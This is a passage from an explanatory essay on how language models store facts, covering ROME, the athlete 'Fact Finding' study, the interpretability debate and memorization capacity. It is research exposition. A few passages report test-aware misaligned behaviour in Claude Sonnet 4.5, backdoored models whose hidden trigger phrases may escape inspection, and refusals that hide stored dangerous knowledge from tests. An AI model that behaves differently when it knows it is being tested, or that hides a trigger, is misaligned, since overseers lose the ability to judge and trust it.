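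The formula could also reveal facts that the model did not output. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, the model will usually repeat "Oslo". On 11,891 prompts of this kind, GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2 per cent of the time, while the formula, applied to the name's vector, ranked it first 54 per cent of the time.

Rohweder and colleagues found the same uneven pattern in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model. The formula matched the model's answer for 87.5 per cent of capitals but only 7.5 per cent of people's fathers. They argue that the difference comes mainly from how strongly a name evokes the answer on its own, rather than from some relations being inherently more linear than others. They measured this by following each name with the prompt "is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. Across 28 relations, this measure had a correlation of 0.74 with the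 formula's success. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69, and in some of them a simpler measure did at least as well.

They also tested whether the formula's two parts could be separated. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the constant part of the "capital" formula with the part that the "largest city" formula calculates from the country's name. This combination gave 12 correct capitals, as many as the original "capital" formula, while the constant part alone gave none. The constant part therefore seems to represent the question and the calculated part the entity, although the formula works for only about half of these countries.

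The dataset makes some relations look easier than they are, because researchers usually check only the first token of the answer. On prompts about where people had studied, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. Names can also lead to the wrong entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top association was whistleblowing, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for that work.

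### What facts share and what each fact needs

The path for the Eiffel Tower contains both general mechanisms and stored entries:

| Step | Shared by many facts | Specific to a name or fact |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the name | Attention to the preceding pieces | The entry for that combination of pieces |
| Adding attributes | The position and the range of layers | The attributes themselves |
| Reading the question | Heads and MLPs that raise all cities or countries | Little or nothing |
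| Selecting the answer | Attention to the name, and for some relations a nearly linear map | Links stored in particular heads |

The shared column takes about a page to explain and would cover thousands of facts, while the last column grows with every entity the model stores facts about. This fairly strongly supports the division between mechanisms and stored facts, at least for simple questions with short answers.

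But a short explanation in words can correspond to a large object in the model. In GPT-J, the matrix W for one relation has about 17 million entries, far more than a list of the facts it retrieves would need. The matrix is useful as an explanation because it works on names that were not used to calculate it.

### A table without fixed addresses

Each entry in a table in a computer's memory has an address, and only overwriting the entry at that address changes the answer. Causal tracing seemed to provide such addresses for facts, and Meng and colleagues found that, on average, edits worked best in roughly the layers where tracing showed the largest effects.

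*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this held for individual facts by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and editing each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Edits worked very well at every layer tested except the last, including layers where the tracing effect was small.

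They repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In every case, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation.

They suggest this is because an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. This is plausible because every layer adds its update to the same residual stream, so one strong update can outweigh several weaker ones. Tracing may still show correctly where the model carries a fact during normal use, but a successful edit does not confirm that location or prove that the old fact is gone. Chughtai and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Thibodeau which suggests that ROME may simply add a "loud" fact that drowns out the original.

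The picture of a table does fit the finding that ROME edits work in only one direction. Changing the answer to "The Space Needle is in" does not change the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Similarly, a phone book sorted by name is little help in finding whose number you have. Chughtai and colleagues think this one-way storage partly explains the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A".

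The model therefore seems to look facts up by name, but one fact can be spread over several layers and over both MLPs and attention. This makes facts harder to separate from the mechanisms around them, because there may be no single component to remove.

### Recognizing a fact before producing it

The same table entry, "France, capital, Paris", answers both "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?", so a table can answer either both questions or neither. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested whether models learn to answer both kinds of question together. They invented 150 facts, such as a drug that cures a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences per fact. The models came from four families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. During training, the researchers checked whether each model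 could produce the right answer, accept the right answer when shown it, and reject a wrong one.

In every family, the models learned to recognize the facts before they could produce them. At some points recognition was well above chance while production was close to zero. Most models eventually learned to do both. When training continued on unrelated facts, production collapsed quickly, while recognition declined more slowly and stabilized at a higher level.

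The researchers then replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models switched to producing the new answers but accepted both old and new as correct. Davidson and colleagues point out that the new sentences never said the old answers were wrong, which is also how most facts change in the real world.

The researchers found a similar gap in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they tested the models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could often recognize older or less widely reported results that they could not produce. The researchers could not control how often these facts appeared in training, so this evidence is less direct.

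Some kinds of storage would behave like this, though a plain table would not. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure, can check whether an item belongs to a set without storing the item. With about ten bits per item, it wrongly accepts about 1 per cent of items outside the set. It can't list its contents, and the basic version can't delete anything, so after an update it would accept both the old pair and the new one.

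Nobody has shown that language models contain such a filter. A simpler possibility is that training strengthens each link gradually. A weak link to the right answer may be enough for the model to choose it over one wrong candidate, but not enough to rank it above every other token in the vocabulary. Under either explanation, a link can be partly stored, and a new answer need not erase the old one. A test for dangerous knowledge that asks a model to produce the answer could therefore miss facts that the model would recognize.

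## Which sport an athlete plays: an attempt to explain the lookup itself

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tried to find out how a model's neurons turn a name into stored attributes. The team studied one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. Neel Nanda, first author on the modular addition study, led the research. The results appeared that December in five posts. *Fact Finding*, the main post, describes the attempt as a failure, although a useful one.

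The researchers chose facts because they wanted to study superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Superposition suits facts because there are always more worth storing, and they rarely interfere with each other. For example, the model doesn't need to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, and the researchers guessed that it had memorized more facts than that.

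### From 32 layers to five

The model was Pythia 2.8B, the smallest one that could do the task competently for many athletes. Each prompt gave one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and then an athlete's name followed by "plays the sport of". The researchers started with a larger list from the Wikidata database and kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. If the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it had no information about, it would be right about 333 times. The threshold was meant to exclude most of these lucky guesses, but the researchers acknowledge that some probably remained.

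They then removed as much of the model as they could. An attention head in layer 16 (counting from 0) reads the sport from the last token of the name. They combined its weights with the output weights for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" to get a linear formula that scores the three sports and could replace everything from layer 16 onwards. Next they removed the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards.

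| What was left | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 100%, because of how they chose the athletes |
| The formula in place of layer 16 and everything after it | 98% |
| Also no text before the name and no attention from layer 2 | up to 94% |
| Also no MLP layers after layer 6 | 85% |
| Also no MLP in layer 1 | 81% |

Removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic, because these layers bring the first name to the surname's position. For athletes with two-token names, the researchers could simplify this step to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. Five MLP layers, 2 to 6, with about 10,000 neurons each, turn that sum into a sport. They were right 86 per cent of the time on a filtered set of athletes. Stopping at layer 6 is slightly arbitrary, since accuracy keeps rising after it, but the researchers believe the later layers mostly strengthen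 an answer already there.

### Joining the name in one step

Starting from a sum makes the lookup difficult. Suppose a neuron adds a number for the first name to a number for the surname, and activates when the total passes a threshold. If it activates for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, their two totals together exceed twice the threshold. The totals for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan add up to the same amount, so at least one of those names must activate the neuron too. The layers therefore need something like a logical AND, a response to "Michael" and "Jordan" together that is greater than the sum of the responses to each.

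One neuron can compute the AND of an athlete's two names if its threshold is too high for either name to reach alone. Under the simplest hypothesis, which the team called single-step detokenization, many neurons do this independently, and each directly adds every fact the model has stored about the person.

If so, the five layers should work in parallel, with no layer depending on what an earlier one computed. The researchers tested this by replacing what one MLP layer passes to another with its average value. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut the connections from layer 2. This is only weak evidence against parallel processing, because layer 2 might do something trivial that the later layers rely on, such as doubling the surname's vector whatever the name is.

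The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The researchers found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and switched off the neurons one at a time. How much a neuron mattered for one fact barely correlated with how much it mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year the NBA drafted him (1984) and the year he played in the Olympics (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

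The most elaborate test looked at neurons that feed the attention head directly, which should compute the AND themselves. For each neuron, the researchers calculated

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(another Jordan) − E(another Michael) + E(neither),

where E is the average activation for names of that kind. A perfect AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and a neuron that simply adds up the two names gives zero. They then compared the excess in a neuron's input with the excess in its output. In the median case, the neuron's own threshold contributed only about 23 per cent of the total, so earlier layers had already done most of the work. The team warns against leaning too heavily on a difference of differences that involved many subjective choices, but the three results together make the single-step hypothesis very unlikely.

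### Scrambling the name first

In the other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", the model first scrambles its input and then looks up the facts. A hash function turns an input into a value that looks random, so that similar inputs no longer have similar values. The first few MLP layers would scramble the sum in this way until the vector for Michael Jordan had almost nothing in common with the one for Michael Smith. A neuron in a later layer could then respond to every basketball player without responding to Michael Duncan. Only the later layers would have to store facts, since even an untrained network scrambles its input reasonably well. Separate neurons could look up Jordan's sport and his team, which would fit the result for the nine facts.

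Nobody on the Google DeepMind team expected the strict version to be true, because even if training had first produced a pure hash, further training would have added useful information to it. But the strict version makes clear predictions, and the team tested several.

A pure hash contains no usable information about the sport, so a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) should do no better than chance in the scrambling layers and improve sharply where the lookup begins. The researchers trained probes on 80 per cent of the names and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose fairly steadily through layers 2 to 4, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The rise before layer 5 rules out the strict version of the hypothesis, in which layers 2 to 4 only scramble the names.

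A pure hash would also process famous and unknown names in the same way. The researchers tested this by combining their athletes' first names and surnames in every possible way, which produced many unknown names. The MLP outputs were larger for the known names.

A third test did give hashing some support. If a layer only added up contributions from the two names, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same total as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLP layers went 60 to 70 per cent of the way towards completely destroying this equality. Scrambling would have this effect, but so would any method of computing an AND, so the result is only weak evidence for hashing in particular.

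The researchers did find one neuron with a recognizable role. This neuron, in layer 5, is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete about 89 per cent of the time. Holding it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its role is to strengthen a baseball signal that is already present, but it was still more active for the baseball player 83 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the directions that carry that signal. On Wikipedia text, the neuron was also active for the word "External" in "External links", so it doesn't respond only to baseball.

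They describe another experiment on this neuron as a cautionary tale. To see whether it used information specific to each athlete, they removed the part of each athlete's vector that the other athletes' vectors could reproduce. The neuron still scored about 60 per cent, where chance is 50. This looked like evidence for a lookup, but one of the researchers noticed that the removal could leave some of the shared signal behind. If every baseball player's vector is a common "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, the other vectors can't reproduce that direction exactly.

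The team's best guess is a partial version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers mix scrambling with some real information about the sport and later layers reinforce that information. They think their evidence broadly supports this version but admit that it is extremely hard to falsify. This seems a serious weakness, because many untidy mechanisms would produce the same results.

### 1,500 facts and 50,000 neurons

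*Fact Finding* acknowledges a weakness in its study, which used very few facts (1,500) for the number of neurons involved. The team expects even Pythia 2.8B to store more than 50,000 facts, of which athletes' sports were just a convenient subset.

Choosing among three sports takes at most 1.6 bits, so the whole table of answers takes less than 2,400 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* estimates that models store 3.64 bits per parameter. At that rate, the table would fill around 650 parameters. The five layers have roughly 250 million parameters, so almost everything their neurons do must serve some other purpose. A storage scheme that is orderly across all the facts could look like noise to someone who sees only the athletes.

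The team also trained toy networks, with one or two MLP layers, to memorize random labels for pairs of integers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the team knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked. This suggests that the shortage of facts wasn't the main obstacle. It is hard to know how much weight to give this evidence, though, because the team left the experiments out of the posts. LawrenceC asked about them in the comments, and the team later replied that the results were uniformly negative.

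Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, suggested retraining the five layers to change a single athlete's sport and recording which weights changed. Nanda replied that this could not show whether the retraining had altered the old fact or added a new one elsewhere that cancels it out, which was also a problem with ROME.

### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

After the experiments, Google DeepMind's researchers asked whether the explanation they had been looking for could exist. They borrowed a distinction from physics. A microstate of a gas specifies the position and velocity of every molecule, while a macrostate gives only properties such as temperature and pressure. In the same way, a microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", picks out a single example or a few closely related ones. A macrofeature, such as "first name is George", applies to many examples and could support a general rule.

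The argument then runs as follows:

1. A circuit explains a computation through intermediate states that mean something, such as the last digit of a sum.
2. In pure memorization, no macrofeature of the input helps to find the answer. If one did, it would also help with examples the network had never seen, and the task would not be pure memorization.
3. The intermediate states can therefore contain only macrofeatures that don't affect the answer, or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures.
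4. No circuit built from readable features can explain the lookup, unless one counts writing out the entire table.

The athlete network contains macrofeatures that don't affect the answer. For example, the residual stream carries "first name is George" all the way to the output, but this explains little about how the network finds George Brett's sport. The macrofeature "plays baseball" is relevant, but it is the answer itself, and the network obtains it only through the lookup.

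A mixture of microfeatures is just a weighted list of athletes. Google DeepMind give the hypothetical example of a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on. To see how such lists can add up to a table of facts, imagine three neurons that push the model towards basketball with positive numbers and towards baseball with negative ones:

| Athlete | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Total |
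|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James (basketball) | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan (basketball) | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Aaron Judge (baseball) | 1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| George Brett (baseball) | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Each neuron is wrong about at least one athlete, but all four totals have the right sign. Training only has to find one of the very many sets of numbers that produce the right totals. In the "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic, most neurons' lists had a short description, such as "results between 150 and 180", but neuron A's list has no description shorter than the list itself.

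A real athlete's surname alone predicts the sport somewhat better than an uninformed guess, and the researchers suspect that the model also uses the cultural origin of names. Recalling real athletes' sports is therefore memorization with some rules of thumb, like forming English plurals, and it is reasonable to look for readable features that implement the rules. The researchers don't think such rules could come anywhere near the model's actual accuracy, so the model would still have to memorize most athletes as exceptions.

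### What the argument rules out

The second step of the argument is true by definition, so the conclusion almost certainly holds for pure memorization. But a given set of facts may not closely resemble pure memorization. If someone finds a useful macrofeature, the argument still stands but doesn't apply to that part of the task.

It also doesn't rule out every explanation of how a lookup works. An ordinary hash table converts "Michael Jordan" into a meaningless number and finds "basketball" at the place in memory with that number. The number is not a macrofeature, but a programmer can explain the procedure in a paragraph. Neural networks can also store facts in an intelligible way, since Dugan and colleagues constructed MLPs by hand that hold arbitrary facts. Hash and lookup would have been an explanation of this kind if it had passed the tests.

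Google DeepMind accept this. They suggest, for example, that each neuron might be a weak classifier whose errors are unrelated to those of the others, so that the sum is far more reliable than any one neuron. Their objection is practical, because they know of no efficient way to search through such hypotheses, and each one they falsify leaves similar ones that are still possible and often harder to test. They also doubt that success would be of much use. This seems the more important point for safety, because an inspector can know how a hash table works without knowing what is in it.

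The lookup may be so hard to read because a readable one would be inefficient. *Fact Finding* points out that a neuron for each entity would be easy to interpret but would waste capacity. If GPT-3 stored its knowledge this way, 4.7 million people, places and things would use up all its neurons. Nothing in training favors a readable arrangement over a dense one that holds more.

### Leaving the lookup as a black box

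The team advised other researchers to stop trying to explain the lookup and to treat it as a black box instead. Every language model starts with a table that gives each token its own vector, and nobody expects to find an algorithm behind the entry for "cat". The team proposed thinking of the early MLPs the same way, as a table of "multi-token embeddings" that supplies a vector for each name the model recognizes. Researchers can then study which attributes the vector represents and how later circuits use them.

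They have several reasons for thinking that little would be lost. Once the attributes are there, they are easy to read, since a linear formula can extract the sport. The layers that use the facts probably also matter more for questions about a model's behavior than the layers that retrieve them. And the lookup hardly depends on context, because the sport was still readable when the model saw only the name, so these layers have little to do besides add facts. Google DeepMind also tested whether early layers in general process only nearby text. It found that they do specialize in nearby text, but that cutting off the earlier text still somewhat worsened the model's performance.

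The black-box position is much safer for names than for memorized strings in general, partly because names make up a small set of inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token combinations, and running all of them through a few layers would take only modest computation today. Someone could therefore read out everything the athlete circuit stores about two-token names without understanding how the circuit works. For strings of ten tokens, there are about 10^47 combinations, which is far too many to run.

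The researchers acknowledge that, without an account of the mechanism, it is hard to verify that one has found all the facts the layers supply. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how much of the model's performance on typical text can be explained by the facts found so far. This would expose a large gap, but probably not a missing fact that comes up once in a billion words, since such a fact barely affects the average.

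They also accept that their failure is "meaningful evidence against the goal of fully reverse-engineering everything in the model". They gave up after six or seven person-months of full-time work, when they increasingly suspected, but were far from sure, that the lookup might be fundamentally uninterpretable. This did not make them much more pessimistic about the value of interpretability for safety, because they had envisioned explaining the crucial parts of a model while leaving many smaller black boxes in place. They studied only athletes, and they warn that recall may work differently when it takes several steps or draws on knowledge with a richer structure.

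### The hope that memorization is not where the thinking happens

In a comment on *Fact Finding*, LawrenceC agrees that the lookup may have no good mechanistic explanation. He points out that the black-box position must then assume that no "interesting" cognition depends largely on uninterpretable memorization. If that is true, researchers could recognize the circuits behind any dangerous capability and act on what they find without knowing how the model retrieves the facts those circuits use, or even what all the facts are. He presents this as a hope and offers no evidence for it.

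He compares it to an older idea about AI systems with an intelligible top level. People could mostly explain why AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was so good by describing its search procedure and how it trained by playing against itself, without understanding the neural networks inside it. The hope is that language models similarly have readable circuits at the top and stored facts underneath.

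His hard case is canary strings, which are random strings that the model has memorized. Michael Jordan is famous enough that a sufficiently large sparse autoencoder would probably find a feature for him, and other circuits use that feature in many contexts. A canary string has no internal structure for such a tool to find. There may also be no later circuit to inspect. For athletes, an attention head collects the sport and uses it, but the memorized continuation of a canary string is already the output.

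Reciting memorized text isn't dangerous in itself, and anyone can read the text and judge it. The hope would be less justified if a model's actions, and not just its wording, depended on a memorized string, as they do in models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a particular phrase appears. The circuits for everything such a model does after the phrase appears could be readable, but an inspector who didn't know the phrase might never see them run.

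### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Nanda became more negative about the project. In a later review, he still thought it had been worth trying and trusted its analysis of the circuit, but he considered the results "fairly negative". He had seen little research that built on them, and thought people should pursue other approaches. He thought the project's main benefit was moving him away from trying to explain whole models. By July 2025, in an interview with Wiblin for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he had a more modest aim. He thought that picking up 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using, 90 per cent of the time, should be enough to help people muddle through if they combine interpretability with other techniques.

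For stored facts, that standard is more useful for monitoring than for inspection. A monitor only has to notice a fact while the model is using it. An inspector who has found 90 per cent of the entries in a table cannot infer the other 10 per cent from them.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's whole interpretability team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The researchers wrote that ambitious work, including their own, had made disappointing progress, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. They did not call that goal useless and could not rule out reaching it with more time. They now choose a concrete task that stands in for a safety problem, try the simplest methods first and judge the work by whether it helps with that task.

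Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations associated with the awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8 per cent. They needed to know how the model represents the conclusion that it is in a test, but not how it reaches that conclusion. The team had recommended the same approach for athletes two years earlier. It has the same limitation here, because the researchers already suspected what to look for.

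In another of the team's examples, sparse autoencoders revealed that models represent whether they know facts about an entity. This discovery did not require explaining the lookup, although the team now values it more as evidence that the tool can find unexpected things than for what it shows about facts. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on some other tasks, including attempts to make models unlearn knowledge.

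The best recent case for explaining whole models is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay published the same month by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team. It compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values. Each printout gives only a few bits of information, and a programmer who switches to a proper debugger often discovers several false assumptions at once. The essay also argues that methods nobody understands may stop working without warning in future models, while people who know why a method works can better judge when it will fail.

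The essay presents simpler circuits as a sign of progress. A well-known 2022 study needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, and it left out the MLPs. OpenAI's researchers have since trained models from scratch with far fewer connections, and explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The next goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018. The author admits that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of interpretability, and that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

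The essay's ambition seems most vulnerable with models that recall facts, and none of its examples involves one. A reply posted below the essay argues that reality is very detailed, that AI systems inherit much of this detail, and that no person can hold all of it in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to each question doesn't fully solve the problem, because the person would still need to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The athlete study illustrates the objection concretely, since most of the inherited detail consists of entries like "Tim Duncan, basketball" that no rule can shorten.

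But researchers taking the ambitious approach train their own models, so they can penalize arrangements that are hard to read, which the athlete study could not do. A model that kept separate neurons for separate entities would still hold a long table, but people could find the entries and check them one at a time. It would have to be larger to hold the same knowledge, and nobody has shown that such a model could compete with an ordinary one.

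Others object to the pragmatic position on different grounds. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that comparing interpretability with simpler methods on the same task selects for work that improves the score, even if it produces no understanding. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that AI does not have to be a black box, although the company has a commercial interest in this being true.

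The two camps disagree less about memorized facts than the titles suggest. Both could accept a long table that nobody has compressed, but they disagree about whether somebody must be able to read all of it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda raises the possibility that large numbers of advanced AI systems could do interpretability research. That could change the answer, because they could inspect every feature that a sparse autoencoder finds, which would be far too much work for people. But the table would be no shorter, and the systems could still miss canary strings, for which a sparse autoencoder may have no feature.

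## Synthetic biographies and obscure facts: how much a model can store

The athlete study could not explain how a model looks up a fact. Measuring how many facts a model stores is easier because it doesn't require explaining the lookup, but it does require training data with a known information content. Nobody can say exactly how much information a passage of ordinary text contains, so researchers invent the data.

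### Two bits per parameter, or 3.6

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on biographies of fictional people. A program draws each person's attributes at random from fixed lists and writes them into sentences, so the lengths of the lists determine how much information the biographies contain. For example, a birthplace drawn from 200 cities takes 7.6 bits to store and a university drawn from 300 takes 8.2. A million people with just these two attributes would take about 16 million bits.

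The probabilities that a trained model gives to the right answers show how much of this information it has stored. A model that has stored nothing about a person gives the right city a probability of 1 in 200. If training raises this to 1 in 2, the model has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these gains, divided by the number of parameters, and arrived at about 2 bits per parameter. This figure applies when each fact appears around 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it drops to about 1 bit per parameter.

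Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens instead of biographies. They trained GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of these strings until the amount stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The two figures probably differ mainly because the studies count different things. Morris and colleagues count every token in a random string, since each one is new information, whereas much of a biography is phrasing that carries no facts. The parameters used to handle phrasing and recognize names add to the model's size but contribute little to the stored total. The amount of training also matters, as the drop from 2 bits to 1 suggests. For facts, 2 bits seems the more relevant figure, because a fact is only useful if the model can recall it when given a name.

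At 2 bits each, 8 billion parameters hold at most 16 billion bits. An institution's founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, which takes about 9 bits, so the model could store around 1.8 billion founding years. This assumes that it stores nothing else, not even grammar, and uses no bits to distinguish real institutions from nonexistent ones. If that distinction took another ten bits per name, about what a Bloom filter needs, each entry would take 19 bits and the total would fall to about 840 million.

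Other simplifications make the estimate too low. Most founding years take fewer than nine bits to encode, since far more institutions date from the twentieth century than from the sixteenth. The calculation also assumes that each fact is a separate entry, which experiments on memorized graphs call into question.

### Questions that reasoning cannot answer

If a model can store only a few bits per parameter, the facts it knows set a minimum on its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* by Bojie Li (first posted in April 2026 and since revised), who is not the Li who worked with Allen-Zhu, uses this idea to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models.

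The test has 1,400 questions whose answers a model should not be able to work out, such as when a minor museum opened or what a little-cited computer scientist studies. For the computer scientists, the model must also name a paper, system, institution or co-author, so a lucky guess at the field doesn't earn full marks. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs in the third tier, for instance, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The last tier contains questions that none of the six could answer.

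Li then tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size alone explained 91 per cent of the variation. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the score by only 2.3 points on average and made no difference in the hardest tier, as one would expect if the answers have to be stored.

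The 1,400 answers take up almost no room. At nine bits each, they total 12,600 bits, which 6,300 parameters could hold. According to Li, a small model misses the obscure ones because facts that appeared more often in training have filled its capacity. The score therefore measures how rare a fact can be before the model fails to store it.

A model may not store a fact even when its subject is famous. For the most prominent entities in the test, models correctly answered 73 per cent of questions about names but only 47 per cent of questions about founding years. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and worse on those of towns.

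### No gain over time

Models of a given size have improved quickly at other abilities. The "densing law" is an observed trend in which capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this applied to obscure facts, scores on Li's test would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed model size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no gain.

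Li compared this with the scores developers publish for other tests. The table's figure for his own test is slightly different because it is based on the 93 models from the size calibration.

| Test | Content | Models | Monthly gain at fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
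| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 30 | 1.99 |

To explain the contrast, Li divides a model's parameters into three groups:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

The groups hold facts, procedures (such as reasoning and following instructions) and knowledge of language. Better training can reduce the number of parameters needed for procedures and language, but the information content of facts sets a minimum on the number needed to store them.

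This equation treats stored facts and shared mechanisms as separate terms in a sum. Li assumes this division and did not look for it inside any model. In the models that researchers have examined, the two are less clearly separated. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit contains a small lookup table, and some attention heads both move information and store facts. It is unclear which term should include a parameter used for both.

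The flat trend doesn't depend on the division, but it has other possible explanations. Developers may have included fewer rare facts in recent training data, or repeated them less often, because such facts have little commercial value. In that case, models could have become better at storing facts without scoring higher on the test.

### How far to trust the probes

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-analysed the first version of the study. The lack of improvement over time held in every check they ran, including separate checks that allowed for differences between developers and between model families. They add that the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li's result limits its scope but doesn't refute it.

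Two problems undermined his size estimates, which in the first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The text said that wrong answers could push a model's score in a tier below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated small models' scores and distorted the fit. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion.

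Li's revision drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. For every model, the band extends roughly a factor of three in either direction. It is probably too narrow above one trillion parameters, where Li had few open models to calibrate against.

The study is a single-author preprint. In reply to the re-analysis, Li wrote that he had produced the paper, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days, without internal or external review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. It seems reasonable to rely on the flat trend, which others have checked, and to treat the individual size estimates as rough guesses.

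Li's finding about mixtures of experts, models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, calls for the same caution. The models' total size predicted their scores better than the number of parameters in use at once, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This suggests that facts are spread across all the experts. But Sturb and LawrenceC found a smaller gap when they compared typical errors. In the first version, predictions from the active parameters were only about 13 per cent worse.

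A refusal earns no points, so scores for models that often refuse are lower bounds on what they have stored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15 per cent of the fifth-tier questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85 per cent. The overall score fell from 72.6 to 51.1 per cent, although the newer model may well have stored as much. Scores on tests for dangerous knowledge are also lower bounds, because a model may have stored a fact that it declines to state.

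### Memorized examples in a toy network

A figure in bits per parameter doesn't show how a network arranges what it stores. Anthropic published an early clue in January 2023, almost a year before the athlete study. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network on inputs with 10,000 features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being active. The network had to compress every input into two numbers and then reconstruct it, so it could keep only a little of the information.

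When the researchers trained it on only a few examples, the network gave each example its own direction in the plane and spaced the directions evenly, so that five examples, for instance, formed a pentagon. When they trained it on many thousands, it represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. At dataset sizes in between, the arrangement was messy, and over part of that range more data made the network worse on new inputs.

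The memorizing network's features looked disordered when plotted, but its training examples formed a simple structure. This gave some hope that memorization in larger networks might also look simple when plotted the right way.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the main results and then repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network stored that example alongside four general features and dropped the fifth feature. Memorized examples and general features can therefore compete for the same two dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each has its own group of parameters.

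Henighan and colleagues left open whether real models memorize in a similar way. Their network also had an easier task than factual recall, because it only had to reproduce its input rather than link a key to an unrelated value.

In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, Boris the Brave (2025) trained a small network to memorize a completely random table of bits, a task closer to factual recall. The network stored about 2 bits per parameter and spread the solution fairly evenly across its neurons. The best solution Boris the Brave could construct by hand stored only 1.58 bits per parameter, so part of the trained network's method remained unexplained.

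### Writing facts into an MLP without training

Instead of dissecting trained networks, some researchers build networks designed to store facts. Dugan and colleagues constructed an MLP that turns each key into a short code, then expands the code into an answer. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), a team with many of the same members, later found a simpler method in *MLPs are Hebbians*. Their method starts from a Hebbian memory, a decades-old model that stores key-value pairs by adding a term for each pair to a single matrix.

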